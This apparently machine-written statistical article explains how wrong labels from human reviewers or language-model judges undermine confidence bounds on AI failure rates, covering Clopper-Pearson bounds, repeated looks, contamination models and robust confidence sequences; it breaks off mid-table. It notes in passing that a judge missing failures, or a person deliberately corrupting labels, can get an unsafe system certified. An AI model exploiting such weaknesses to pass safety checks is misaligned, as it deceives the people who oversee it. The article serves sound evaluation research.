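# Confidence bounds on failure rates when some evaluation labels are wrong

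## What a bound on a failure rate promises, and how wrong labels break it

A confidence bound on a failure rate is an upper limit on how often an AI system fails, which an evaluator computes from a sample of the system's outputs. The standard calculation treats every label in the sample ("failure" or "pass") as correct. Some labels are wrong, though, and when the failure rate is a fraction of one percent, even a few wrong labels can change the bound substantially.

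An evaluator draws test items, usually prompts, at random and runs the system on each to get an output. Each output has a true label, which is "failure" if the output violates the evaluator's standard. It also has a recorded label, which comes from a human reviewer or from a judge, a language model or classifier that labels outputs in place of a human. A clean label is one that the evaluator takes to be correct, usually because it comes from careful human review. The failure rate θ is the probability that the output on a randomly drawn item is truly a failure. The observed failure rate q is the probability that the recorded label is "failure", rightly or wrongly. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction to certify language models, that is, to show that θ is below a threshold θ0 while keeping the chance of passing a system with a failure rate of θ0 or above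 small.

A failure rate depends on what counts as an item. Anthropic reported in its model card for Claude 2 that on 4 of 328 held-out prompts the model gave a response that scored as more harmful than a fixed refusal. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, computes an exact 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many were harmful, so readers cannot use the card to calculate the rate per response, which is the rate users experience.

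### The bound when every label is right

The usual tool is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which dates from 1934 and works by elimination. Take a candidate value p for the failure rate and ask how probable it makes a count as low as the one in the sample. If that probability is below α, the permitted error probability, strike p out. The upper bound is the point where the striking out begins. For x failures in n items it is the p that solves

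P(at most x failures in n items, each failing with probability p) = α,

which is the one-sided form that Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, sets out. With x = 0 the left-hand side is just (1 − p)^n, the chance that n items in a row all pass, and the bound is 1 − α^(1/n).

Suppose an evaluator labels 3,000 outputs and finds no failures. At α = 0.05, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/3000), or about 0.10%. A quicker way to get this figure is the "rule of three", which puts the 95% bound at roughly 3/n after n items without a failure. One failure among the 3,000 would have raised the bound to 0.16%, and two to 0.21%.

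The 95% refers to the procedure's coverage, which is the probability, over imagined repetitions of the whole evaluation, that the interval from zero up to the bound contains θ. A system with a failure rate of 0.10% or more would have at most a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 items without a failure. This does not mean that θ is below 0.10% with probability 95%, because that statement would need a prior belief about θ.

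Statisticians call the Clopper–Pearson bound exact because its coverage is at least 1 − α whatever θ is, while the approximate methods that Thulin compares with it can fall short for some values of θ. The bound is often higher than it needs to be, though for a safety certificate that is better than being too low. In the example with 3,000 items, the bound is never below 0.0998%, so coverage is 100% for any system whose true failure rate is lower than that.

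The number of items needed grows in inverse proportion to the threshold. According to Kaur, ruling out a failure rate of 1% at the 5% level takes 299 items without a failure, ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995, and ruling out 0.01% takes 29,956. So the 3,000 outputs in the example support a certificate at θ0 = 0.1%, with five to spare. A run without failures on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 adversarial prompts, supports only a bound of 0.57%.

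These bounds require independent items from the distribution that the claim is about. Benchmark prompts often come from templates and paraphrase families, which makes the effective sample smaller. Kaur shows that with families of ten prompts and a correlation of 0.1 within each family, 3,000 prompts carry roughly as much information as 1,580 independent ones. A clean run on one distribution of prompts also doesn't bound the failure rate under another, unless something links the two. An evaluator could solve both of these serious problems and still have wrong labels.

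### What wrong labels do to it

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, apply Clopper–Pearson to the probability that a language model gives a harmful answer to a fixed prompt. They assume access to a "safety oracle", a function that marks text as harmful or harmless, which can be a blacklist of words, a trained classifier or a human moderator. The mathematics works for any of these, but the bound applies only to the probability that the oracle marks the answer as harmful. Kaur states explicitly that a harm rate is always a rate under some scoring rule, and that a stricter judge that also flags borderline answers yields a higher one. In both works, the bound is on q.

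Two error rates connect q to θ. The judge's TPR is the share of true failures that it flags, and its FPR is the share of true passes that it flags. A recorded failure is either a true failure that the judge caught or a true pass that it flagged by mistake, so

q = TPR·θ + FPR·(1 − θ) = FPR + (TPR − FPR)·θ.

Missed failures (true failures with the label "pass") pull q below θ, and false alarms push it up.

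Now take a judge that never raises a false alarm but catches only 40% of failures, and a system with θ = 0.2%, twice the threshold of 0.1%. Then q is 0.08%, which is under the threshold. Suppose the evaluator treats the recorded labels as the truth and issues a certificate whenever the 95% upper bound falls below 0.1%. The binomial distribution gives the chance that this unsafe system gets its certificate:

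| Items labelled | With clean labels | With the judge's labels |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.25% | 9% |
| 30,000 | less than one in a million | 24% |
| 300,000 | effectively zero | 98% |

More data makes the problem worse. Sampling error shrinks as n grows but label error does not, so the interval narrows around 0.08% and the evaluator becomes more confident in the wrong number. At 3,000 items the interval is still wide enough to give some accidental protection against this mistake, but at 300,000 it is not.

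An evaluator who knew both error rates could correct for them by solving the equation for θ, which gives θ = (q − FPR)/(TPR − FPR). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies this correction to a judge's estimate of accuracy and credits it to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. In the example, the evaluator would divide the bound on q by 0.4, so 3,000 items without a recorded failure would support a bound of 0.25% on θ. But the 0.4 is hard to determine. And if TPR is close to FPR, the denominator is close to zero, so small errors in either rate cause large errors in θ. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) reports that diagnostics can reveal when a comparison between models is unreliable but cannot fully fix the problem when the judge is poor.

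Some label errors do no harm, or only reduce the number of questions a system answers. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes a system that answers a question only where an upper bound on its error rate is low enough. In the paper's experiments, randomly flipping 1%, 5% and 10% of the calibration labels raised the observed error rate and therefore the bound, so the system became more cautious. With 5% of the labels flipped, it declined to answer nearly half of the questions. The paper presents this as highly desirable, because the noise makes the system answer less often without making it less safe.

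That is true of random flips when failures are rare, because nearly all the labels are then passes and nearly all the flips are false alarms. But it offers little reassurance in the example of the 3,000 outputs, where the record contains no failures. A labeller who flipped 1% of labels at random would produce about 30 false alarms there, and the chance of seeing none is less than one in a trillion. Every wrong label in that record must be a missed failure. If up to 1% of the labels are wrong, as many as 30 of the outputs could be failures, a rate of 1%, which is ten times the bound of 0.10%.

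### Looking more than once

The bound can also lose its 95% coverage when every label is correct. Labels cost money, and, as *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, an evaluator may wish to check the uncertainty after each query and stop once the estimate is accurate enough. But the Clopper–Pearson bound guarantees its coverage only at a single sample size, chosen before the evaluator sees the data.

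Consider a system that fails at exactly 0.1%, with clean labels throughout. It has a 5% chance of getting through 2,995 items without a failure and earning a certificate that it should not have, and that already uses up the whole of α. Suppose that the evaluator, having met one failure, carries on to 4,742 items, where the bound for a single failure drops below 0.1%. The second chance brings the probability of a false certificate to 7.6%. Two more chances, for two failures at about 6,290 items and three at about 7,750, bring it to nearly 11%. With unlimited patience and budget the evaluator is practically certain to certify the system in the end. (Looking does no damage by itself. An evaluator who gives up at the first failure can check the count after every item, because the only route to a certificate is still the same unbroken run of 2,995.)

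Medical trials have long had this problem. Armitage and colleagues calculated in 1969 that a test with a nominal error rate of 5% has a real one of 14.2% after five equally spaced looks, 37.4% after 100 and 53.0% after 1,000. The textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis* repeats these figures. One repair is to use a stricter threshold at every look. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson showed that ten looks raise the error rate to nearly 20%, and that a threshold of 1.07% at each look brings it back to 5%. But this works only if the evaluator fixes the number of looks in advance.

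A confidence sequence lifts that restriction. The idea goes back at least to Darling and Robbins in 1967, and Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, define it as a series of intervals C1, C2, C3 and so on, one after each observation, such that

P(θ lies in Ct for every t ≥ 1) ≥ 1 − α.

An ordinary interval satisfies the weaker condition that, for each t separately, θ lies in Ct with probability at least 1 − α. The two conditions differ in whether "for every t" is inside the probability or outside it. Howard and colleagues prove that their condition is equivalent to coverage at any stopping time, including one that the evaluator picks based on the data so far. Their intervals are wider than ordinary ones, but they find the increase modest. One of their constructions stays within a factor of two of the width of the usual fixed-sample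 interval while the sample grows by five orders of magnitude.

When failures are rare, an unsuitable confidence sequence can make the bound much wider. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) puts a margin of √(log(2 log₂(2n)/α)/(2n)) on either side of the observed rate. After 3,000 items without a failure, at α = 0.05, that margin is 3.2 percentage points, more than thirty times the Clopper–Pearson bound. Reducing it to 0.1% would take about 3.4 million items without a failure. Unlike some other confidence sequences, this formula does not account for the very low variance of a rate near zero.

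None of this helps with wrong labels. A confidence sequence built on recorded labels covers q at every moment, so the evaluator can stop at any time and still have a valid bound on q, but not necessarily on the true failure rate.

### Three ways back to the true rate

Wang and Ramdas (2023), in *Huber-Robust Confidence Sequences*, assume only that the corruption of the data is at most ε, so their interval cannot shrink to zero width however much data arrives. Feng and colleagues instead model the judge's errors. They estimate its true and false positive rates from a small set of outputs with human labels, then account for the uncertainty in those estimates when testing on a much larger set that only the judge has labelled. The third approach, prediction-powered inference, uses clean labels for a random subset of the outputs and the judge's labels on the rest to sharpen the estimate. A bad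 judge makes this interval wider but does not make it wrong.

Which of these is best depends first on which errors occur. An evaluator who assumes only a cap on label errors must allow for the case where every wrong label in a clean run is a missed failure. One who models the judge can do much better if the judge misses failures at a steady rate, but may do worse if the misses fall mostly on kinds of output that the small human-labelled set lacks.

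Whether label errors are accidental or deliberate also matters. A tired reviewer misses failures by accident, but a person who wants the system to pass can choose which labels to corrupt. An error rate measured on ordinary outputs is then a poor guide to the errors that person will introduce.

Each approach takes something as given, either the cap itself, the stability of the judge's error rates, or the correctness of the labels that the evaluator calls clean. Wang and Ramdas treat ε as known and write that, to the best of their knowledge, no earlier work either removes that requirement or proves it necessary.

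## Assuming only a cap on the share of wrong labels

An evaluator cannot learn anything about the failure rate θ from labels without assuming something about the labeller. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove this for language models that sort items into two classes. Suppose that a judge flags 5% of outputs. It may be flagging 5% of the true failures and 5% of the true passes, in which case its labels are unrelated to the truth and θ could be anything from 0 to 1. More data cannot rule this out. Assuming that the judge is at least as likely to flag a true failure as a true pass does not help, because equal rates satisfy that condition too. A 95% confidence interval that allows for such a judge must run from 0 to 1 at least 90% of the time.

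Adding judges doesn't solve this either. Since Dawid and Skene in 1979, statisticians have estimated raters' error rates from the pattern of agreement between them, but the method typically requires that raters' errors be independent given the true label. Chen and colleagues drop that assumption, arguing that language models share training data and alignment procedures and so may share mistakes.

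The evaluator therefore has to assume something about the wrong labels, and a cap on their share is close to the weakest assumption that works. Modelling the judge's errors requires more information. For example, the method in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) needs a "gold standard" set of outputs labelled by both an expert and the judge. An evaluator who assumes a cap needs only one number, ε, and doesn't have to know which way the errors go or which outputs are more likely to be mislabelled. The labeller can be a person, a model or a list of forbidden words.

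The cap comes from robust statistics, where Huber introduced it in 1964 to find estimates that a few bad observations cannot change much. Horowitz and Manski (1995), in *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data*, instead asked which values of the true quantity are compatible with the data and the cap. One objection is that nobody knows the cap, and Luo and Gao (2024), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals*, point out that the data will not reveal it because Huber's model puts no restriction on the bad observations. Horowitz and Manski (1992), in *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data*, the working paper behind the 1995 article, reply that an analyst who leaves out the cap and reports a single estimate is no better off, because she cannot then say how far the estimate may be from the truth.

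Their method handles the wrong labels first and the limited sample second. Manski's *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (2003) recommends this separation for statistical inference in general. The first step therefore assumes that the evaluator has unlimited labels and knows q exactly.

### Errors that ignore the truth

In Huber's model, each recorded label is correct with probability 1−ε, and with probability ε a draw from some other distribution replaces it. The replacement ignores the truth, so an item's true label has no effect on its chance of getting a replacement or on what the replacement is. Horowitz and Manski call this contaminated sampling. When there are only two labels, a single unknown number describes the replacements, namely the probability r that a replacement is "failure". Then

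q = (1−ε)θ + εr, and so θ = (q − εr)/(1−ε).

The evaluator doesn't know r. If every replacement is "failure", r is 1 and θ is as low as it can be; if every replacement is "pass", r is 0 and θ is as high as it can be. Hence

(q−ε)/(1−ε) ≤ θ ≤ q/(1−ε),

except that the range stops at 0 and at 1. With q = 5% and ε = 2%, the failure rate lies between 3.06% and 5.10%. If the true replacement probability is below ε, the possible values of θ still lie within this range.

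The lower end is almost two points below the observed rate, but the upper end is only a tenth of a point above it. Nineteen out of twenty recorded labels are passes, so replacing labels without regard to the truth can create many false alarms but hide few failures. Huber's model implies that the judge's TPR is at least 1−ε and its FPR is at most ε. Chen and colleagues derive a range for θ from minimum values of TPR and 1−FPR, and setting both minimums to 1−ε gives exactly Huber's range. An evaluator who adopts Huber's model with ε = 1% therefore makes the strong assumption that the judge catches at least 99% of failures.

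### Errors that depend on the truth

Horowitz and Manski also analyse corrupted sampling, in which errors may depend on the truth in any way at all. Let m be the share of all items that are missed failures and f the share that are false alarms. The observed rate loses the missed failures and gains the false alarms, so

q = θ − m + f, and so θ = q + m − f.

If at most a share ε of labels is wrong, m + f is at most ε, so θ lies within ε of q. With q = 5% and ε = 2%, θ is between 3% and 7%.

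This is also the range under total variation (TV) contamination. The TV distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event, and for a label with two values it is simply the gap between q and θ. The TV condition is slightly looser than a cap on the share of wrong labels, since it also admits a labeller whose many missed failures and many false alarms cancel out, but the range for θ comes out the same. Wang and Ramdas note that every distribution Huber's model allows is also within TV distance ε of the true one. Their confidence sequences bear Huber's name but hold for the larger set. (Neither model covers an adversary who sees the whole sample before choosing which labels to change.)

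With ε = 1%, the two ranges for θ are as follows.

| Observed failure rate q | Huber contamination | TV contamination |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% to 1% |
| 0.1% | 0% to 0.101% | 0% to 1.1% |
| 1% | 0% to 1.01% | 0% to 2% |
| 5% | 4.04% to 5.05% | 4% to 6% |
| 50% | 49.49% to 50.51% | 49% to 51% |

When the observed rate is near 50%, the choice of model changes the width of the range by a factor of about two. Horowitz and Manski give an example using American household incomes in 1989. The Census Bureau's survey missed 4.5% of households and got incomplete answers from at most another 7.6%. The Bureau filled the gaps with imputed figures, so at most 12.1% of the records were faulty. The published figures put 51.5% of households below $30,000. The true share was between 44.8% and 58.6% if a household's income had no bearing on whether it answered, and between 39.4% and 63.6% if income could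 have mattered in any way. The Bureau knew how many answers were missing, but an evaluator cannot count wrong labels without checking them.

At failure rates near zero, where safety evaluations operate, the upper ends differ far more. Huber's upper end exceeds q by a small fraction of q, while the TV upper end exceeds it by the whole of ε. In both models, the lower end reaches zero once ε reaches q. A recorded failure rate of 0.9% with a 1% cap on wrong labels is therefore compatible with a system that never fails.

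### What the cap does to a clean run

In the example of 3,000 outputs with no observed failure, the evaluator doesn't know q but has a 95% upper bound on it, the Clopper–Pearson figure of 0.0998%. Putting this figure in place of q in the upper end of each range gives a 95% bound on θ. With ε = 1%, the bounds are

- under Huber contamination, 0.0998% / 0.99 = 0.1008%;
- under TV contamination, 0.0998% + 1% = 1.0998%, or about 1.10%.

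Wrong labels barely increase the required sample size in Huber's model. A certificate at θ0 = 0.1% takes 3,025 items without a recorded failure, 30 more than with clean labels. Suppose that the system failed on 1% of items, or about 30 of 3,000. Because Huber's model replaces labels regardless of the truth, each failure would stay on the record with a probability of at least 99%, and the chance that none showed up would be less than one in a trillion. Under TV contamination, which labels are wrong can depend on the truth, so all 30 failures could be missing from the record.

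Failures in a safety evaluation are usually harder to label than passes. *NL-PAC* (Anahtarci, 2026) describes an instruction to label comments as toxic or safe that doesn't mention sarcasm. On one reading a sarcastic attack is toxic, and on another only a literal insult is. Suppose the evaluator intends the first reading and the judge follows the second. The judge would pass every sarcastic attack but label the other comments correctly, so its overall accuracy would be high if few comments were sarcastic. More generally, the paper points out that a labeller can be accurate on average but uninformative on exactly the items where the readings differ.

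The earlier judge catches 40% of failures and raises no false alarms, so on a system that fails on 0.2% of items, only 0.12% of its labels are wrong, far below a cap of 1%. But Huber's model with ε = 1% allows the judge to miss only 1% of failures, and this judge misses 60%. Huber's correction lowers the chance of a false certificate at 300,000 items from 98% to a little over 96%. The evaluator would have to set ε to 60% for Huber's model to cover this judge, while the TV bound covers it with ε = 1%.

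"1% of labels" can mean the share of failures that the judge misses or the share of the judge's passes that are really failures. Chen and colleagues also show that if at most a share δ of the recorded passes are failures, then θ is at most q + δ(1−q), which for a clean run is nearly the TV bound. When failures are rare, a judge can miss most of them and still be wrong about very few of its passes. Huber's model therefore understates the threat from missed failures, and an evaluator who knows only that few labels are wrong has to use the TV range.

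### The width floor

The TV bound of 1.10% consists almost entirely of ε, and that part does not shrink as the sample grows. The proof compares two situations. In one, the system never fails and every label is correct. In the other, the system fails on a share ε of items and the labeller passes every one of those failures. Both respect the cap, and both produce a record that contains nothing but passes. Any calculation based on the record gives the same bound in both situations. This bound has to be at least ε, because a lower one would be wrong every time the system really failed at the rate ε. (A bound that involved some random draw could go below ε, but only with probability α or less.)

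Under TV contamination, then, an evaluator cannot certify any failure rate below ε, however many items the record has. By the same argument, a two-sided interval must be at least 2ε wide if q is between ε and 1−ε. Systems with failure rates of q−ε and q+ε can then produce records with exactly the same distribution, so the interval has to cover both rates, and it misses at least one of them with probability at most 2α.

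Wang and Ramdas use the same kind of argument for the mean of general numerical data and obtain a floor of σ√ε, where σ is a known limit on the standard deviation. A failure rate is also a mean, that of labels scored 0 or 1, but its floor is proportional to ε rather than √ε. The σ√ε floor doesn't apply because its proof needs corrupted observations with the value σ/√ε, and a label can only be 0 or 1. For example, the labels' standard deviation is at most 0.5, so with σ = 0.5 and ε = 1% the formula would give a floor of five percentage points, but the proof would need labels with the value 5.

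Under Huber's model, a recorded failure rate of zero (q = 0) implies a true failure rate of zero (θ = 0), so when no failures are recorded, the upper bound on θ approaches zero as the run gets longer. An evaluator who used this model with 300,000 passes and no recorded failures would report an upper bound of about 0.001%, even if the labeller had missed every failure.

Anahtarci proves a related floor for a classifier trained on labels whose source doesn't reveal which reading of an instruction is intended. In the worst case, the classifier's error rate is at least half the share of inputs for which more than one label is admissible, however many labels it learns from. An audit of Qwen 2.5–3B, a small open language model, certified a positive floor for one prompt but none for a paraphrase of it or for prompts that stated exact rules. The floor in that setting may therefore depend on the wording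 of the instruction, which an evaluator can easily change.

### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

The TV floor depends on a judge that misses every failure. An evaluator who can rule that out can often get a tighter bound. If the judge catches at least a fraction a of failures, θ is at most q/a and also at most q + ε, and the evaluator can use the smaller of the two. For 3,000 passes with ε = 1%, the TPR bound q/a is smaller once a exceeds about 9%, so knowing that the judge catches one failure in ten gives a tighter bound than knowing that 99% of its labels are right. If the judge is known to catch half of failures, the bound falls to 0.20%.

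This is a serious argument against relying on the cap alone. But the minimum TPR has to hold for the failures this system produces, including any kinds missing from the sample on which the evaluator measured it. The TV bound remains valid as long as hidden failures make up at most a share ε of all outputs. When an evaluator mainly worries about unfamiliar failures, the labeller could realistically miss all of them.

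With no recorded failures, the evaluator needs roughly 3/(θ0−ε) items to show that the failure rate is below θ0, so the number grows as the cap ε approaches the threshold. For θ0 = 0.1%, clean labels require 2,995 items, a cap of 0.05% requires 5,990, and a cap of 0.09% requires 29,956. At a cap of 0.1%, no number of items is enough. Lowering the cap on wrong labels often reduces the bound more than adding items does. With ε = 1%, going from 3,000 to 30,000 passes lowers the bound from 1.10% to 1.01%, while halving ε and keeping the 3,000 items lowers it to 0.60%.

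Language models that act as judges can be much too inaccurate for this method. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna correctly labelled 81.56% of sessions as successes or failures. A cap that covers this judge, and any bound on θ based only on that cap, must be at least 18.44%. The paper's evaluation also uses ground-truth labels for a random sample of sessions, rather than relying on a cap. A cap alone is useful mainly when the labels are very good or the threshold is high.

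### Why a certificate needs only one end of the range

Certifying that θ is below θ0 requires only an upper bound on θ. If U is a 95% upper bound on q, then U + ε is a 95% upper bound on θ, and the whole 5% error probability can go into U. Splitting it between an upper and a lower bound would raise the upper bound for the 3,000 passes only from 1.10% to 1.12%, because ε makes up most of the bound. With clean labels, splitting it would raise the number of items needed to certify a failure rate below 0.1% from 2,995 to 3,688.

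A two-sided interval needn't split the error probability between its two ends. Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, distinguish between an interval that covers the entire range of possible values with probability 95% and one that covers the true value with probability 95%. Covering the true value is easier because, if the range has some width, the true value can be close to only one end. An error at the far end is then unlikely to make the interval miss the true value, so the evaluator can place a one-sided 95% bound at each end.

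With 150 recorded failures among 3,000 items and ε = 2%, the standard error of the observed rate is 0.40 percentage points. An interval meant to cover the entire range from 3% to 7% must extend 1.96 standard errors beyond each end, from 2.22% to 7.78%. An interval meant to cover only the true failure rate must extend 1.645 standard errors beyond each end, from 2.35% to 7.65%. Both intervals are large-sample approximations, whereas the one-sided bound U + ε keeps its coverage at any fixed sample size if U is the Clopper–Pearson bound.

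The shortcut fails when ε is very small compared with the standard error. The true value is then close to both ends of the range, and coverage drops towards 90%. Imbens and Manski fix this by widening the margin from 1.645 to 1.96 standard errors as the range narrows. Stoye (2007), in *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, later found that their general result tacitly requires an unusually precise estimate of the range's width. This requirement doesn't matter with a cap on label errors, because the evaluator sets the width by choosing ε instead of estimating it from the data, at least when q is not too close to 0 or 1.

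The lower end matters to someone who wants to show that a system is unsafe. With clean labels, seven failures among 3,000 outputs are enough to conclude at the 5% level that θ exceeds 0.1%. If up to 1% of the labels may be wrong, even thirty recorded failures could all be false alarms, and the same conclusion requires 44 recorded failures.

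## Confidence sequences that tolerate contamination

The bound U + ε holds only at a sample size chosen in advance, because U is a Clopper–Pearson bound. An evaluator who wants to check the bound as labels arrive, and suspects that some labels are wrong, needs a confidence sequence for θ itself. Wang and Ramdas construct one, which they believe is the first of its kind in any setting. Like most recent confidence sequences, it treats a statistical test as a series of bets.

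### Wealth as evidence

Suppose a bettor doubts that the failure rate is as high as some value m. She starts with one unit of wealth and bets on passes. Write X = 1 for a label that says "failure" and X = 0 for a pass. Before each label she chooses a bet size b, and the label then multiplies her wealth by

1 + b(m − X).

A pass therefore multiplies her wealth by 1 + bm, and a failure multiplies it by 1 − b(1 − m). The expected factor is 1 if the failure rate is exactly m and less than 1 if the rate is higher. In both cases, her expected wealth after the next label, given everything so far, is at most her current wealth. A process with this property is called a supermartingale. Her wealth also stays nonnegative as long as b is at most 1/(1 − m).

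Ville proved in 1939 that a nonnegative supermartingale starting at 1 has a probability of at most α of ever reaching 1/α. For α = 5%, suppose the bettor quits as soon as her wealth reaches 20. If she had more than a 5% chance of reaching 20, her expected wealth on quitting would be above 1, which no quitting strategy can achieve in a game that is fair or unfavorable to her. So an evaluator who sees the wealth reach 20 can reject the claim that the failure rate is m or more, no matter when this happens or how often she looked before.

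To get a confidence sequence, the evaluator runs one such game for every candidate value m, using the same labels. After each label, she keeps the values for which the bettor's wealth has not yet reached 1/α. For a two-sided interval, she also needs bettors who bet on failures, and she splits α equally between the two sides. The Clopper–Pearson bound eliminates candidate values in the same way, but uses a tail probability instead of wealth.

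When there are no failures, the two agree exactly. At the largest permitted bet, 1/(1 − m), each pass multiplies the wealth by 1/(1 − m), so n passes bring it to 20 when (1 − m)^n falls to 0.05. Ruling out a failure rate of 0.1% takes 2,995 passes, as before. But a single failure multiplies the wealth by zero, and the bettor can never recover. She is the evaluator from the earlier example, who gives up at the first failure and can therefore check the results as often as she likes. With a bet of 0.5 she would need 5,993 passes, but a failure would only halve her wealth.

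### Charging the bettor for possible corruption

This argument fails when labels are wrong because the bettor bets on the recorded labels. If missed failures bring the observed rate q below m, her wealth can grow large even though the true failure rate is m. Wang and Ramdas fix this by charging her in every round at least as much as contamination could add to her expected winnings. This works only if her winnings in a single round are bounded.

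Their main result is for numerical data with no natural limit. The true distribution has an unknown mean μ and a standard deviation of at most σ, the recorded distribution is within TV distance ε of it, and a corrupted observation can be any number. With the plain bet above, a single corrupted value of a billion could decide the test. Wang and Ramdas therefore first pass each observation through a bounded function φ, taken from Catoni's earlier work on heavy-tailed data. Near zero φ(x) is close to x, but it stays at log 2 for every x above 1 and at −log 2 for every x below −1. Before any charge, the bettor's wealth is multiplied by e^φ(b(X − μ)), which always lies between 1/2 and 2, so a single observation can at most double or halve it.

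The charge has two parts, one for ordinary noise and one for corruption.

- The function satisfies e^φ(x) ≤ 1 + x + x²/2. When x = b(X − μ) and the data are uncorrupted, the middle term averages to zero and the last to at most b²σ²/2, so the expected factor is at most 1 + b²σ²/2.
- If two distributions are within TV distance ε, the expected value of a bounded function can differ between them by at most ε times the length of the function's range. Here the range runs from 1/2 to 2, a length of 1.5, so contamination can raise the expected factor by at most 1.5ε.

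Dividing each round's factor by 1 + b²σ²/2 + 1.5ε therefore makes the game once again fair or worse for the bettor, whatever the contamination, as long as it stays within the cap. The 1.5 depends on the heights at which the chosen function flattens out.

One bettor who bets that the mean is higher than m and another who bets that it is lower, each with an error probability of α/2, give the confidence sequence of Wang and Ramdas's Theorem 1. After t observations it consists of all values m for which

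|φ(b₁(X₁ − m)) + … + φ(b_t(X_t − m))| ≤ log(2/α) + the sum over all rounds i of log(1 + b_i²σ²/2 + 1.5ε).

With probability at least 1 − α, the true mean satisfies this at every t. The sum on the left decreases steadily as m rises, so the two endpoints can be found by bisection. The proof assumes only the per-step cap, so the errors need not be independent. In a simulation where each observation had a one in nine chance of being corrupted, this confidence sequence always contained the true mean, whereas one by Howard and colleagues that assumes clean data stopped containing it.

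### Why the bet stays constant

The usual advice to shrink the bets roughly like 1/√t, so that the interval narrows towards a point, fails once there is contamination. In every round 1.5ε is deducted, however small the bet, and once the bets are small enough, the bettor's winnings no longer cover the deduction.

A rough calculation from the width proof shows the trade-off. In large samples, the proof can guarantee that a value at distance d from the true mean drops out of the interval only if d exceeds about

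bσ² + 3ε/b.

The second term becomes very large when the bets are small, and the first grows with the size of the bets. Both stay small when b is a constant multiple of √ε/σ, which makes d a multiple of σ√ε. Wang and Ramdas also tested this on normally distributed data with corrupted values around 1,000. They tried bets that shrank at two different rates, stayed constant, or grew, and only the constant bets kept the interval from widening without limit.

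Their Theorem 2 bounds the width of the interval. If ε is at most 1/7, the bet is constant at √ε/(2σ) and there are more than (4/ε)·log(4/(αδ)) observations, then the width is at most 28σ√ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The smallest achievable width for data of this kind is σ√ε, so the interval is within a factor of 28 of the best possible. That factor comes from the proof rather than the formula for the interval, so real intervals are narrower.

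### What the guarantee is worth for labels

For labels, with σ = 1/2 and ε = 1%, the guaranteed width is 28 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 1.4. This guarantee is uninformative because a failure rate always lies between 0 and 1, and at α = δ = 0.05 it applies only after about 2,950 labels. Under the companion guarantee for tests, the wealth grows exponentially if the true mean exceeds the tested value by more than 14σ√ε, which is 70 percentage points for labels with a 1% cap.

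The computed interval is tighter than its guarantee, but still much looser than the simple bound U + ε, which was 1.10%. For the 3,000 passes, the formula of Theorem 1 with the recommended bet gives an upper limit of about 17% on the failure rate. Choosing the constant bet to suit this particular run lowers the limit to about 8.9%.

Part of the excess, like the σ√ε floor, comes from allowing for corrupted values that no label can take. The method also includes a fixed penalty of 1.5ε per round, because φ spans the same range whatever the bet. The theorem covers a different class of data, so neither is a defect in it. Cho, Luo and Gao (2025), in *Robust Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion*, derive the best possible width for binary data under Huber contamination with a known ε. Up to constant factors, it is √(θ(1−θ)/n) + 1/n + ε, so only the ε term remains in large samples.

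### The betting game for bounded data

Near the end of their paper, Wang and Ramdas add a process for data between 0 and 1. In the notation used here, for a bettor who bets on passes, each label multiplies her wealth by

1 + b(m − X) − εb, with b at most 1/(1 + ε).

The charge in each round is now εb, where b is the size of the bet. Changing a distribution on [0, 1] by at most ε in TV distance shifts its mean by at most ε, so the bet gains at most εb from the shift. The bettor therefore pays in proportion to her stake, and pays nothing in a round she sits out. Wang and Ramdas compare the charge to an insurance cost.

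A pass now multiplies the bettor's wealth by 1 + b(m − ε), and a failure multiplies it by 1 − b(1 − m + ε). These are the factors of the ordinary game against a failure rate of m − ε. Betting against θ ≥ m with a cap ε is therefore the same as betting against q ≥ m − ε and treating the recorded labels as correct. This is the sequential form of the reasoning behind U + ε.

Take ε = 1%, α = 5%, no observed failures and the largest permitted bet, 1/1.01 or about 0.99.

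- To reject θ ≥ 2%, each pass multiplies the wealth by 1.0099, and it reaches 20 after 305 labels.
- To reject θ ≥ 1.1%, each pass multiplies it by only 1.00099, and the bettor needs 3,028 labels.
- At θ ≥ 1%, a pass multiplies the wealth by exactly 1. It never grows, and no number of passes can reject the claim.

For the 3,000 passes, the upper limit is 1.101%, compared with 1.100% for U + ε. Allowing the evaluator to check the limit after every label therefore raises it by about 0.001 percentage points, as long as no failures appear. The slightly larger bet 1/(1 − m + ε) removes this difference, and the wealth still stays nonnegative because the labels can only be 0 or 1.

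In the game against θ ≥ 1.1%, the bettor has 19.5 units after 3,000 passes, just short of the 20 she needs to win. If the next label is a failure, it multiplies her wealth by 0.011 and leaves her with 0.21. She then needs another 4,595 passes to reach 20. The largest bet suits an evaluator who is confident that the record will contain no failures, but false alarms alone can make that unrealistic.

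With smaller bets, wealth grows more slowly, but a failure doesn't wipe it out. The table below compares bet sizes in the game against θ ≥ 2%, again with ε = 1%. Its last column divides log 20 by the average growth per label, which gives roughly how many labels it takes to multiply the wealth by 20 when 0.5% of labels are "failure".

| Bet | Passes needed if there are no failures | Extra passes needed to make up for one failure | Labels needed if 0.5% are failures |
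|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 305 | 398 | wealth shrinks |
| 0.5 | 601 | 137 | about 1,940 |
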